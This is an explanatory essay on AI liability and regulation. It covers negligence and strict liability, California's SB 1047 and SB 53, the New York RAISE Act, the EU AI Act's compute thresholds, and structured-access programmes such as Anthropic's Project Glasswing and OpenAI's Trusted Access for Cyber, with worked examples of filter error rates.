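In the scanning example, a certified developer that skipped the 10-cent check might owe nothing, because skipping a single check is probably ordinary rather than gross negligence. Whether anyone ran the check would depend on the private body's standards. A good auditor could require it before anyone was hurt, whereas a court normally acts afterwards. Ball also points out that only about half the money awarded in American tort suits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under a government scheme for vaccine injuries. But his plan includes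 no such scheme, so some victims would get nothing.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball had earlier suggested that AI companies and their business customers could share risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating terms that include compensation for bystanders. One reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. If a careless developer does not pay, the bystander bears the loss, despite having been much less able to prevent the harm. This strong objection also applies to the shield. Unlike a phone company's customers, who can decide whether to use the phone, someone whose hospital records a hacker steals has made no decision about AI.

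California considered a similar plan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described an early version of the bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Another draft would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The bill became law in September 2026, but the official summary of the final version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions neither protection. The law keeps the independent assessors, and the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes their role as voluntary. Developers will therefore need another reason to volunteer, such as reassuring customers or having evidence of care to show a jury.

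### When nobody knows the probabilities

The scanning example assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful, but nobody would know the true figure in advance. If it were one in 1,000, the expected harm would be $25 per script even with the check, and the script would do more harm than good. A jury would have to tell these two cases apart after seeing a single break-in, and would also have to put a value on the safety of people whose networks nobody attacked.

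Under strict liability, the court needs neither estimate, because it only has to measure the damage that occurred. The developer estimates the risk instead, and it usually knows more than a jury does. But whoever sets Weil's subsidy still has to know that the script provides other people with $20 worth of safety, so his plan moves part of the problem from the courts to the government.

Negligence also requires the victim to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, normally by showing that this is more likely than not. The 10-cent check would have stopped half of all misuse, so without other evidence the chance that it would have stopped any particular intruder is 50%, just short of that standard. If every victim failed for this reason, the developer could skip the check without paying any damages.

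Weil relies on this kind of difficulty, which is worse when nobody can trace how a model produced its output. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have followed the warning. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself. That would help some victims, but not those harmed by an intruder whose scanning script worked perfectly, because nothing malfunctioned.

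### Developers that cannot pay

Neither strict liability nor negligence works well for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three safety programmes, and without any of them the chance of the disaster would be 2%.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
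|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The last two columns, calculated from his figures, add the price of each programme to the expected loss. The developer can lose only its $5 billion, so a 1% risk represents an expected loss of $50 million to the developer but $2 billion to society as a whole. Under strict liability the developer therefore chooses the basic programme, although society would be much better off with the comprehensive one.

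Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because more care improves its chance of escaping liability. His figures support this only in part. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will buy it, because a cost of $50 million with no liability is better than one of $60 million. But Learned Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. If a court insisted on that programme, the developer would return to the basic one, because risking bankruptcy would cost less than spending $200 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is adequate for harm on this scale. He adds that a developer already facing ruin may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

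Weil would make developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the victims as punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish or deter, so each would receive $20 million more. This would make the developer pay for the risk while it still had the money.

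The idea addresses the right problem, but a jury would have little basis for choosing 0.2% instead of 0.02%, a difference worth $1.8 billion. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil acknowledges these difficulties and admits that the plan fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a near miss.

He also wants legislatures to require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy or set aside enough money would not be allowed to release the model. This would bring in an insurer with a reason to be cautious. But if Ramakrishnan is right about insurance, some useful models would stay unreleased because nobody could price their risks, rather than because the risks were too high.

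### The incentive not to look

A developer can reduce its legal risk by preventing misuse, but sometimes also by knowing less about it. If its researchers discover that a model helps intruders, their report may become evidence against the developer and support punitive damages. Britain's offence of supplying hacking tools similarly discourages companies from reading their users' conversations. A developer can use its tests to show that it took reasonable care, but only if it acted on what it found.

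A developer can have a perverse legal incentive to release a model's weights rather than host the model, even though releasing them gives it less control. A company that runs a model on its own servers may keep records showing that an intruder used it. If the intruder downloaded an open-weight model instead, the victim may never be able to prove which model it was. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that releasing the weights was itself careless. Strict liability has no such effect, because once a victim has traced the harm to a developer's model, the way the model was released does not affect whether the developer is liable.

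Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or disclose it, and could make directors personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired independent investigators. These measures would help, but they would depend on somebody discovering the harm and winning a lawsuit. In 2024 he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks that highly dangerous abilities are emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.

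## California and the European Union: regulating the model or its uses

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers look for catastrophic risks before anyone was hurt, much as Ramakrishnan now recommends. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The fight over the bill was largely about whether the law should regulate powerful models themselves or only what people do with them. The European Union faced the same choice with its AI Act, which regulates both.

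### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Probably no model on sale at the time had needed that many. It made no difference what a model was for. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training the model, and follow it;
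- be able to shut the model down;
- take reasonable care that the model did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The shutdown rule applied only to models that a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The duty of care also covered copies that other people had altered, unless those people had spent heavily on further training. This broader duty alarmed companies that release open weights.

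The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found somewhere other than a covered model. A developer would therefore not have answered for a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

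### Word processors and electric motors

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, made a more careful version of the hammer argument. He wrote that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of "a web browser, calculator, or word processor" can (quoted in Willison, 2024). If the law made creators liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded lawyers could afford to make general-purpose tools. He wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

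Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued that the bill confused a technology with its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. It makes sense to regulate the bomb, but nobody can build a motor that works only in blenders. Ng thought the same was true of AI models, so he wanted liability only for applications.

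State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and the groups that sponsored it replied that a developer would have done its duty if it tested its model, wrote a sensible plan and followed it, even if a criminal later used the model to cause a disaster. The largest developers had already promised governments that they would run such tests. Wiener also pointed out that small companies do not spend $100 million on training a model.

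This is a good answer to Howard's claim about misuse, because taking reasonable care is much easier than ensuring that no harm occurs. (Howard was writing in April 2024, about an earlier and stricter draft.) It is a weaker answer to his worry about small companies. Many of them build on open-weight models from large developers, and they would have suffered if the duty of care had led those developers to stop releasing their models.

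Ng's comparison works well for a company that builds a model into a medical device, because a regulator can inspect the device and the company, but it works badly for crime. The extortionist who used Claude Code didn't seek approval for an application, and extortion was already illegal, so regulating applications would have added nothing. The developer, however, was in a position to act before the victims were hurt. Also, someone who uses a motor in a bomb still has to design and build the rest of it, while an AI agent can do much of that kind of work itself.

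### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

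Critics of SB 1047 were right that small models can be dangerous too. But that is a reason to add those models to the law, and the bill would not have prevented California from doing so later.

The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, denied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that it restricted basic functions at all. That seems right, since the developer would have written one safety plan for the whole model, and a bank that used the model to answer customers' questions would not have needed another. Newsom was right that the duties did not depend on the setting in which the model was used, but the setting is a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Criminals used Claude Code, which was sold for ordinary programming, to break into hospitals' computer systems.

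### What California and New York enacted instead

Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and selects the companies it covers in three steps:

1. Breadth: the model must be a foundation model, which the law defines as one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
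2. Computing power: it becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.
3. Money: the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

A company that meets all three tests must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown rule and no compulsory audit, so a developer can comply by following an unambitious framework.

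Newsom thus accepted the kind of threshold he had criticised. A badly placed threshold does less damage in SB 53, because a company covered unnecessarily has to publish some documents, whereas under SB 1047 it could have been sued over a disaster.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with some cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53 and adopt the same $500 million revenue test. The amended law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's,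 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European problem of intended purpose

European product safety law usually begins with a product's intended purpose, the use its maker designs and markets it for. For example, a toy has to be safe for a child to chew, but a chisel does not. Before selling a product, the manufacturer states its purpose and tests it against the rules for that purpose.

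The European Commission took this approach when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the Act sorts systems into levels of risk by their intended uses. Most of its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a sensitive use in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice.

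Software for marking university entrance exams is easy to classify, but a chatbot that can also plan a holiday and write a poem is not. If its intended purpose is everything it can do, every general chatbot is high-risk, even when someone uses it to plan a holiday. If it has no particular purpose, no general chatbot is high-risk, and a developer could avoid the rules by not saying what its product is for.

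The Act deals with part of this problem by moving the duties to whoever chooses the purpose. A university that turns a general chatbot into an exam marker takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. This resembles what Howard and Ng wanted. It suits organisations that a regulator can inspect, but it does not help with a blackmailer, who will not disclose his purpose.

Late in the negotiations, lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model is for. The rest of the Act still relies on intended purpose, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, increased that reliance. An AI component in a machine now counts as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property.

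### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act's definition, which Open Future (2025) quotes in full, requires a model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. It must also be possible to build the model into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer supplies the model, whether as open weights or as a paid online service. It excludes models still in research and development until they reach the market.

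The definition does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission offered a test that is easier to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10²³ operations;
- it can generate language, or can make images or video from text.

An earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, according to the law firm Freshfields, so the final version covers fewer models automatically. The Commission regards language as a strong sign of generality, presumably because people can describe almost any task in words.

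The test is only a guide, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing power went into it, while a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is versatile enough.

A higher tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the figure in the higher tier.

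### A chess engine, a mid-sized model and a frontier model

A developer can estimate training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's reference models, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.5 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. Another reference model is above the threshold despite having only 1 billion parameters, because its training took 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

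Three invented models show how the tests work together. The first is a chess engine that plays better than any human and took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, but it fails the test because it cannot generate language, images or video. It would still fail if it printed its moves as text, because choosing chess moves is a single task. The Act's high-risk rules do not cover chess either.

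The second is a mid-sized language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text using 7.2 × 10²³ operations. It can translate, summarise, write simple programs and hold a conversation, so it is clearly general-purpose, but it is far below the higher tier. A model that only transcribed speech would fall outside the general-purpose rules, even if its developer had used the same computing power to train it.

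The third is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. It has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to place the model in the European Union's higher tier and to bring it under SB 53.

| | Training operations | General-purpose in the EU? | Presumed systemic risk? | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
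| Mid-sized language model | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chess engine took more computing power than the mid-sized model but can do almost nothing except play chess. The Commission's test identifies general models mainly through its condition about language, while the minimum number of operations mainly excludes small models.

### Is computing power a good substitute for danger?

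The number of operations is useful to regulators because the developer knows it early. A company has to reserve chips months before it trains a large model, so it can tell a regulator that a powerful model is coming. Nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists, and the testing takes time and expertise. A company can also count operations without deciding what "dangerous" means.

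But the threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can greatly improve its ability to write code without repeating the expensive early training.

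Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall about 23-fold in three years, so an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, less than the mid-sized model used. The estimate is an average over many models, so the computing power needed for a particular ability, such as finding security flaws, might fall faster or more slowly.

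The threshold therefore wrongly includes models that have fallen behind the most advanced ones. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. It also wrongly excludes efficient models that can do what the most advanced ones did a few years ago.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Raising the figure would correct the first mistake and make the second one worse. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the higher tier. If the tier is meant to supervise the few companies with the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the technology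 improves. If it is meant to prevent harm, raising the threshold is harder to defend, because a model that can help somebody attack a hospital does not become safer when better models appear. The 2026 attackers in Anthropic's reports used the company's older or less capable models.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, it had not committed to a change.

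Biology shows another weakness. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) would call a model general-purpose if it could both solve chemical synthesis equations and write treatment plans, even though all its tasks belong to one field. A model that designs proteins may produce no language or pictures, so the Commission's test might not cover it. Newsom's warning about specialised models applies here, because a narrow biological model could be far more dangerous than a chatbot that took a hundred times as many operations to train.

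Computing power still helps a regulator decide which models to examine first, but it is much less useful for deciding that a model needs no examination.

### Which duties concern misuse

Most general-purpose models are in the lower tier, where the duties have little to do with misuse. Their providers must keep technical documents, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties. The developer of the mid-sized model could therefore comply with these rules without checking whether the model writes ransomware. Other laws would still apply, including the EU's ban on systems that make fake intimate images.

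In the higher tier, a provider has four further duties, and an open licence does not remove them:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the way people use the model;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and misuse through good cybersecurity.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers, is more detailed and requires extensive measures against misuse. A provider that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Microsoft would probably sign and that Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainty.

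These duties are close to what SB 1047 would have required, but a regulator enforces them, largely in place of lawsuits. They also avoid Howard's objection, because they require a provider to reduce the risk of misuse, not eliminate it.

### When another firm modifies the model

Suppose a small company downloads the mid-sized model and trains it further to answer questions about tax. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it does become a provider, its documents have to cover only what it changed. If the company cannot find out how much computing power went into the original, it can use fixed figures, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

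This threshold is sensible for the tax company but almost useless against somebody who removes safeguards. A third of the mid-sized model's training is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Retraining it on 10 million tokens of answers to harmful requests would take about 5 × 10¹⁷, roughly 1/500,000 of that. The change could make the model much more dangerous, yet whoever made it would fall far short of counting as a provider.

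*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with changes that other firms make to a developer's model. A government could regulate those firms, but there are very many of them and they may know too little about the original model to find its risks. It could make the original developer guard against dangerous modifications, but the developer cannot predict them all and might restrict useful ones too. Or it could rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, which would be cheaper but might not be enough.

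They expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, along with rules for some other firms if those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Starting with developers is reasonable because there are few developers of powerful models, and they have the money to test how easily somebody could remove a safeguard before they release the weights and lose control of them. A rule for modifiers would work better if it were based on what a modification does, because the number of operations used to make it is a very poor guide to its effects.

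| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One task | The user, who might cheat with its moves | None over downloaded copies | Impossible, because a cheat and a student ask for the same moves |
| Mid-sized model with open weights | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | None over copies already made | Partial before release, and others may undo it cheaply |
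| Frontier model on its developer's servers | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, with mistakes in both directions |

The European rules are strictest for the frontier model, whose developer also has the most control. The mid-sized model has nearly the same range of uses, but its developer has much less control and far lighter duties. The duties are lighter because the model is assumed to be less capable, and its developer can rely on that assumption only while the threshold remains a fair guide to capability.

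### What is in force in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

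The July amendments did not change these duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms, but they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

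The Commission set out to regulate uses, and lawmakers added rules for models almost as an afterthought, but the rules for models took effect first. A developer can already be fined for failing to assess how criminals might misuse its most powerful model, while the main rules for a company that sells exam-marking software are still a year away. These rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many national authorities were not ready.

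Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where those incidents affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently, and to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

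## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1: restricting access or removing an ability

The European rules require the developer of a powerful model to reduce the risk of misuse, but mostly let it choose how. Two companies made very different choices in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills, and let only selected organisations use it. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to make its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking before publishing the weights for anyone to download.

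### Structured access

Anthropic's approach is a form of structured access, which means giving different users different levels of access to a model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compares it to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can refuse the request, record it or close the user's account. A shop has no such control over a hammer it has sold.

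Laboratories that make DNA to order work in much the same way, since they can check each order for sequences that could be used in a biological weapon. A company that sells DNA-printing machines cannot check what its customers print unless it builds screening into the machine.

Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. A developer needs both, because a user who can download a model can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

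A developer can limit how people use its model by changing the model or by restricting who gets access. To prevent its use for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would make the model worse at medicine for everybody, or it could turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. To limit hacking, Moonshot took the first approach with Kimi K3.1 and Anthropic took the second with Claude Mythos.

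Publishing only part of a model does not separate its good uses from its bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive replies of their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the code that made it produce text. Anyone who could replace that code had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies, and the model was useless to everyone else. Shevlane concludes that no level of knowledge is enough for the good uses of such a technology but too little for the bad ones.

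A company that hosts a model can also restrict access or remove an ability after customers have started using it, whereas a toolmaker can't remove one use from all the tools it has already sold. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, and that Anthropic announced on 8 December that Claude would no longer help any customer with codebreaking.

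### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it was a general-purpose model like the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published 244 pages about the model's abilities and risks, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

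Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations such as Amazon Web Services so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies.

Automatic classifiers monitor what these partners do with the model but do not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's document. A partner often has to write a working attack to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, so blocking such requests would defeat the purpose of giving partners access. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on having chosen its partners well.

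The restriction made it harder for outsiders to check whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, and some suspected the company was exaggerating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that an attacker needs, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. If a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but accepts one of 200, vulnerability discovery is noticing the mistake, and exploit development is working out which 200 characters will make the computer run the attacker's commands.

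Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploit development. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of this skill, into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equally good based on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or for tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

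The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical period of 2025. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security company AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

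One of the hardest tests for Mythos Preview was curl, a free data-transfer program whose code many people and AI systems had already checked. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding problems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed. It considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

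This evidence supports the restriction fairly well. The skill that had improved most was writing exploits, which attackers need. Defenders mainly need to find flaws and can usually repair them without writing an exploit, though a successful exploit does prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI expects that if everybody had the model, organisations would have to install security fixes much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

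### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Alongside it, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Version 5.1 of both followed in September. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Mythos answers more of them for approved defenders and researchers.

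Suppose a programmer asks Fable why a web server keeps crashing. Fable can answer, because this is ordinary repair work. If the programmer then asks for an exploit that uses the crash to take over the server, the safeguards may send the request to an Opus model, which can help with part of it or refuse.

When the safeguards flag a request by mistake, passing it to another model does less damage than refusing it, because an honest user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. A criminal whose request is passed on gets no more help than from a model already on sale, though that can still be a lot, as the 2026 attacks using Anthropic's older or less capable models showed.

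If Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, the range of tasks a customer can do depends on the customer's account, not just on the model. A law that classifies models by their abilities would treat the two models alike, although a criminal can sign up for only one of them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It began with automated identity checks and in April added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computers for a living (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Approved customers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for security work. OpenAI's reasoning was that the risk depends on who is using a system and how, as well as on what the system can do (Botcrawl, *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*).

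OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they want to do. Individuals must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. Members without one go back to ordinary access.

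Even approved users do not get the looser rules all the time. OpenAI explains that in Codex, its coding program, they switch on "reduced refusals" for a particular request. With at least one model, the standard safeguards apply to software that does not request the special access. This limits the damage if an approved customer's ordinary software starts passing on requests from strangers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

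### An invented example: a million security requests

Even an accurate filter will make many mistakes if it reads only the text of a request. Suppose a developer receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would miss 50 malicious requests and block 19,980 legitimate ones.

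| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Allowed | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 95% of the blocked requests are innocent (19,980 out of 20,930). The filter wrongly blocks only 2% of legitimate requests, but there are 999 of those for every malicious one, so it blocks far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Cutting the error rate to 1% would still leave 91% of the blocked requests innocent. The rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000 for only half of them to be innocent.

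Better filters will reach a limit, because an honest tester and an intruder may type the same words. An identity check adds information that the words lack. Suppose 600,000 of the requests come from people who passed an identity check showing they work in security, and 20 of those requests are malicious because somebody lied or stole an account. The developer lets this group through and filters only the other 400,000 requests, 980 of which are malicious.

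The filter now blocks 931 malicious requests and about 7,980 legitimate ones. It blocks 12,000 fewer legitimate requests than before and lets through 19 more malicious ones. This seems like a good tradeoff, although those 19 may be unusually harmful. A criminal who goes to the trouble of stealing a security expert's account probably has a serious attack in mind, which is one reason to keep monitoring approved users.

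A developer can also look at accounts instead of single requests. Out of 50 security requests, the original filter will block, on average, one from an honest user and 47 or 48 from an intruder. Closing an account after one blocked request would eventually remove many honest customers, but having somebody review an account after ten blocked requests would affect almost none of them. Intruders can respond by spreading their requests over many accounts, though identity checks make that harder too.

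### What identity checks cost

Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy. A security researcher who joins such a programme gives the company a government document and a description of their work, and the company can connect both to the flaws the researcher asks about. An intruder who stole those records would learn who was studying which weaknesses. Shevlane thinks a company can monitor use in ways that protect privacy, but lists this among the problems that still need work.

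The checks can also be unfair. An honest person without an accepted identity document can't pass them. The American order on Mythos excluded people because of their nationality, which doesn't show whether a particular person is a criminal.

Restricting access may hurt small defenders most. When OpenAI decides what access to approve, it considers how well an applicant can strengthen the wider security "ecosystem", along with identity, risk and intended use. This favours a large security company, whose work protects millions of people, over the only technician at a rural clinic. It is a reasonable way to share a scarce resource, but this access is scarce only because the company limits it. A volunteer who maintains a small free program might have no employer to vouch for them, even if thousands of businesses use the program.

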